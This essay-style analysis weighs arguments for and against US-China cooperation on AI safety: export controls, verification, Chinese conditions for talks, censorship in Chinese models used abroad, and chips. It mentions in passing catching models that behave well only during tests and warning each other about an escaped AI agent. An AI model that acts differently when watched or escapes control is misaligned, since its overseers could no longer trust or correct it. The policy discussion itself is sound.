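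His main evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. The United States sent technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. He also points to China's poor record on arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a struggle by great powers to protect their advantages. China's leaders have not had a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which taught American and Soviet leaders caution. Nine months after the crisis, those leaders signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

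McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculations:

- Loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises.
- Wait for an AI crisis bad enough to change minds.
- Tighten export controls until China is so far behind that it wants limits on American AI, and confine any talks to safety in the meantime.

He favours the last, which he calls "maximum pressure", and thinks it could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He estimated that Chinese companies would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American ones.

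The account of Geneva is credible. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, who is more hopeful about talks, also notes that Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese delegation. But it was one meeting, and complaining about trade restrictions is part of a diplomat's job. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) draws the milder lesson that each side should send both senior officials and real technical experts.

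Events since then can support either side. If Beijing had wanted only chips, the new American restrictions in November gave it a good reason to cancel the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military AI. McGuire could reply that pressure was working as he had predicted, and also that the promise commits China to little, because an army can keep a person involved and still use as much AI as it likes.

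Maximum pressure also has a drawback, because American officials will have less leverage if China keeps increasing its share of domestic chip supply. The Fudan researchers cite a Brookings report arguing that export controls may slow China for a while but speed up its efforts to build its own supply chain. They add that Chinese-made chips already made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

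### What rivals can do without trust

McGuire also argues that nobody could verify that China was complying with an agreement to limit its AI. This is a serious objection to a treaty under which both countries stop training a dangerous kind of model, but a much weaker one to cooperation that involves no promise. If a laboratory in Shanghai explains how it catches models that behave well only during tests, American engineers can try the method on their own models, and they lose little time if it doesn't work.

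MacCarthy and Schonander want China and the United States to hold a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. The two sides would not negotiate, and would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A Brookings commentary quoted by China Daily argues that reducing shared risks "does not require broad trust". Teng, a commentator in China Daily (2026), calls limited cooperation "responsible self-protection" and compares it to the nuclear risk reduction that Washington and Moscow achieved during the Cold War.

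The same contributor to ChinaFile suggests, for example, that the two countries might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The United States would benefit from its own screening even if China did nothing, because it would be harder for a terrorist to buy from an American company.

Former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Presumably Beijing would learn as much about America, so this argument for the talks works only if both governments are careful about what their experts reveal.

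#### Are Chinese officials more worried than they were?

McGuire's argument depends on Beijing caring much more about the race than about the danger, but there are signs that the danger has become a higher priority. The clearest are Xi's July speech and version 3.0 of the national framework. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes earlier ones. At Davos in January, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks with Washington to resume. In Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Just before the May summit, the *People's Daily* named AI safety and climate change as challenges that China and America share.

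Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem and regulate the applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, their safety is an immediate domestic concern. This motive is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on goodwill towards the United States. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and says that China imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

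Lee is more sceptical. She finds that China has a real community working on frontier risk, but thinks it has far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

### Yaqiu Wang on state control and rights

Yaqiu Wang argues that China's governance model as a whole puts sovereignty, state control and deals between governments first. In her view, it gives little attention to groups outside government and makes no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. The Action Plan, for example, includes a promise to protect personal privacy but does not address either of those rights. She thinks the Communist Party intends to use this model to strengthen its own power, and that wider adoption would weaken the protection of rights around the world.

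She also argues that China's content controls still affect its models when they are used abroad. Chinese rules require developers to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and to filter what a model produces. Some of the effects can remain after a foreign company adapts the model. The China Media Project tested a chatbot in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

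The Ugandan chatbot is the most worrying part of her case because it suggests that censorship designed for one country can be useful to the rulers of another. This matters for capacity-building, since a ministry that accepts a free Chinese model may get a political filter that it didn't ask for, or one that it welcomes.

Her evidence about international agreements is more mixed. China stayed out of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and in September 2024 it refused to endorse a plan for ethical military AI. But at the next military summit, in early 2026, the United States stayed out of the joint declaration too. And the non-binding UN resolution that China led in 2024 does stress human rights.

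Many governments would defend the emphasis on sovereignty for their own reasons. A country that has never had a say in writing the rules may welcome a promise to respect its laws, whatever it thinks of Chinese censorship. But the model's appeal to governments doesn't address Yaqiu Wang's concern for the people they rule.

Her criticism has less force against narrow safety work. The United States and China can warn each other about an escaped AI agent without agreeing about free speech, and American officials can take part without endorsing China's internet law. The risk is greater when common standards use words like "safe" and "controllable" without defining them, because censors could then cite those standards to justify censorship.

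### Cai Cuihong's three conditions

Chinese scholars have their own complaints about Western proposals. Cai (2026) restates them as three conditions for cooperation with the United States in *Shared safety responsibility*.

Cai proposes that the two sides exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, and she supports common terms and compatible test formats. She wants the process to be reciprocal and rejects one in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. China could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety checks used as a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering.

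Talks should cover high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, but they should not be used to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists.

Cai wants AI governance to be open, with roles for the UN, international standards bodies, BRICS and others, rather than controlled by a few technological powers. Cai also wants developing countries to help make the rules as well as benefit from them.

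#### Who gets a seat

The complaint about exclusion has some basis. Just Security's *Open Source AI* notes that China is shut out of many forums on AI governance, including the Global Partnership on AI, and it is still outside the international network of testing institutes. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concludes that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards.

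American officials sometimes strengthen the Chinese case. The Fudan researchers point out that Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described AI in September as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation. It is unclear from that response whether Beijing objected more to the idea of slowing down AI development or to being grouped with authoritarian regimes.

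The Western reply is that small groups suit some problems. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power. Meetings of 193 governments tend towards the abstract, as some participants said of the one in Geneva. This is a fair argument for deciding urgent technical questions in a small group that includes China, but it doesn't give poorer countries a reason to accept rules they had no part in writing.

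#### Chips and cooperation

Chinese writers also argue that export controls contradict American calls for cooperation. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* that Xi, in Shanghai, opposed placing one country's security above that of others. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) traces American pressure through three administrations, from the listing of Huawei under Trump to reports that his second administration had considered banning Chinese models. Xiao (2026) finds in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Americans increasingly see AI competition with China as a matter of national security more than of innovation.

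The Fudan researchers go furthest, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. By May, Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. The conditions give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which has raised fears in China of tampering and hidden backdoors. The researchers doubt that Beijing will accept such "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

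McGuire responds that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about nuclear weapons without helping each other build them, and he sees no reason to treat advanced AI differently. A government can sincerely want to prevent an accident and still refuse to sell its rival the chips for a more powerful model. Bessent made a similar point in New York in November, when he said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times.

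This answer is convincing for chips but less so for some other restrictions. The United States could keep its chip controls and still tell researchers clearly which safety work they may do with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List.

Cai's condition on audits is a weak point, because inspectors who may not look at weights, training data or engineering will struggle to confirm that a country has kept a promise about how it trains its models. China might give up less than it seems by relaxing this condition, because many of its best models are open-weight and anyone can already examine the weights. The leading American companies keep their weights secret, so they would have more to protect from inspectors.
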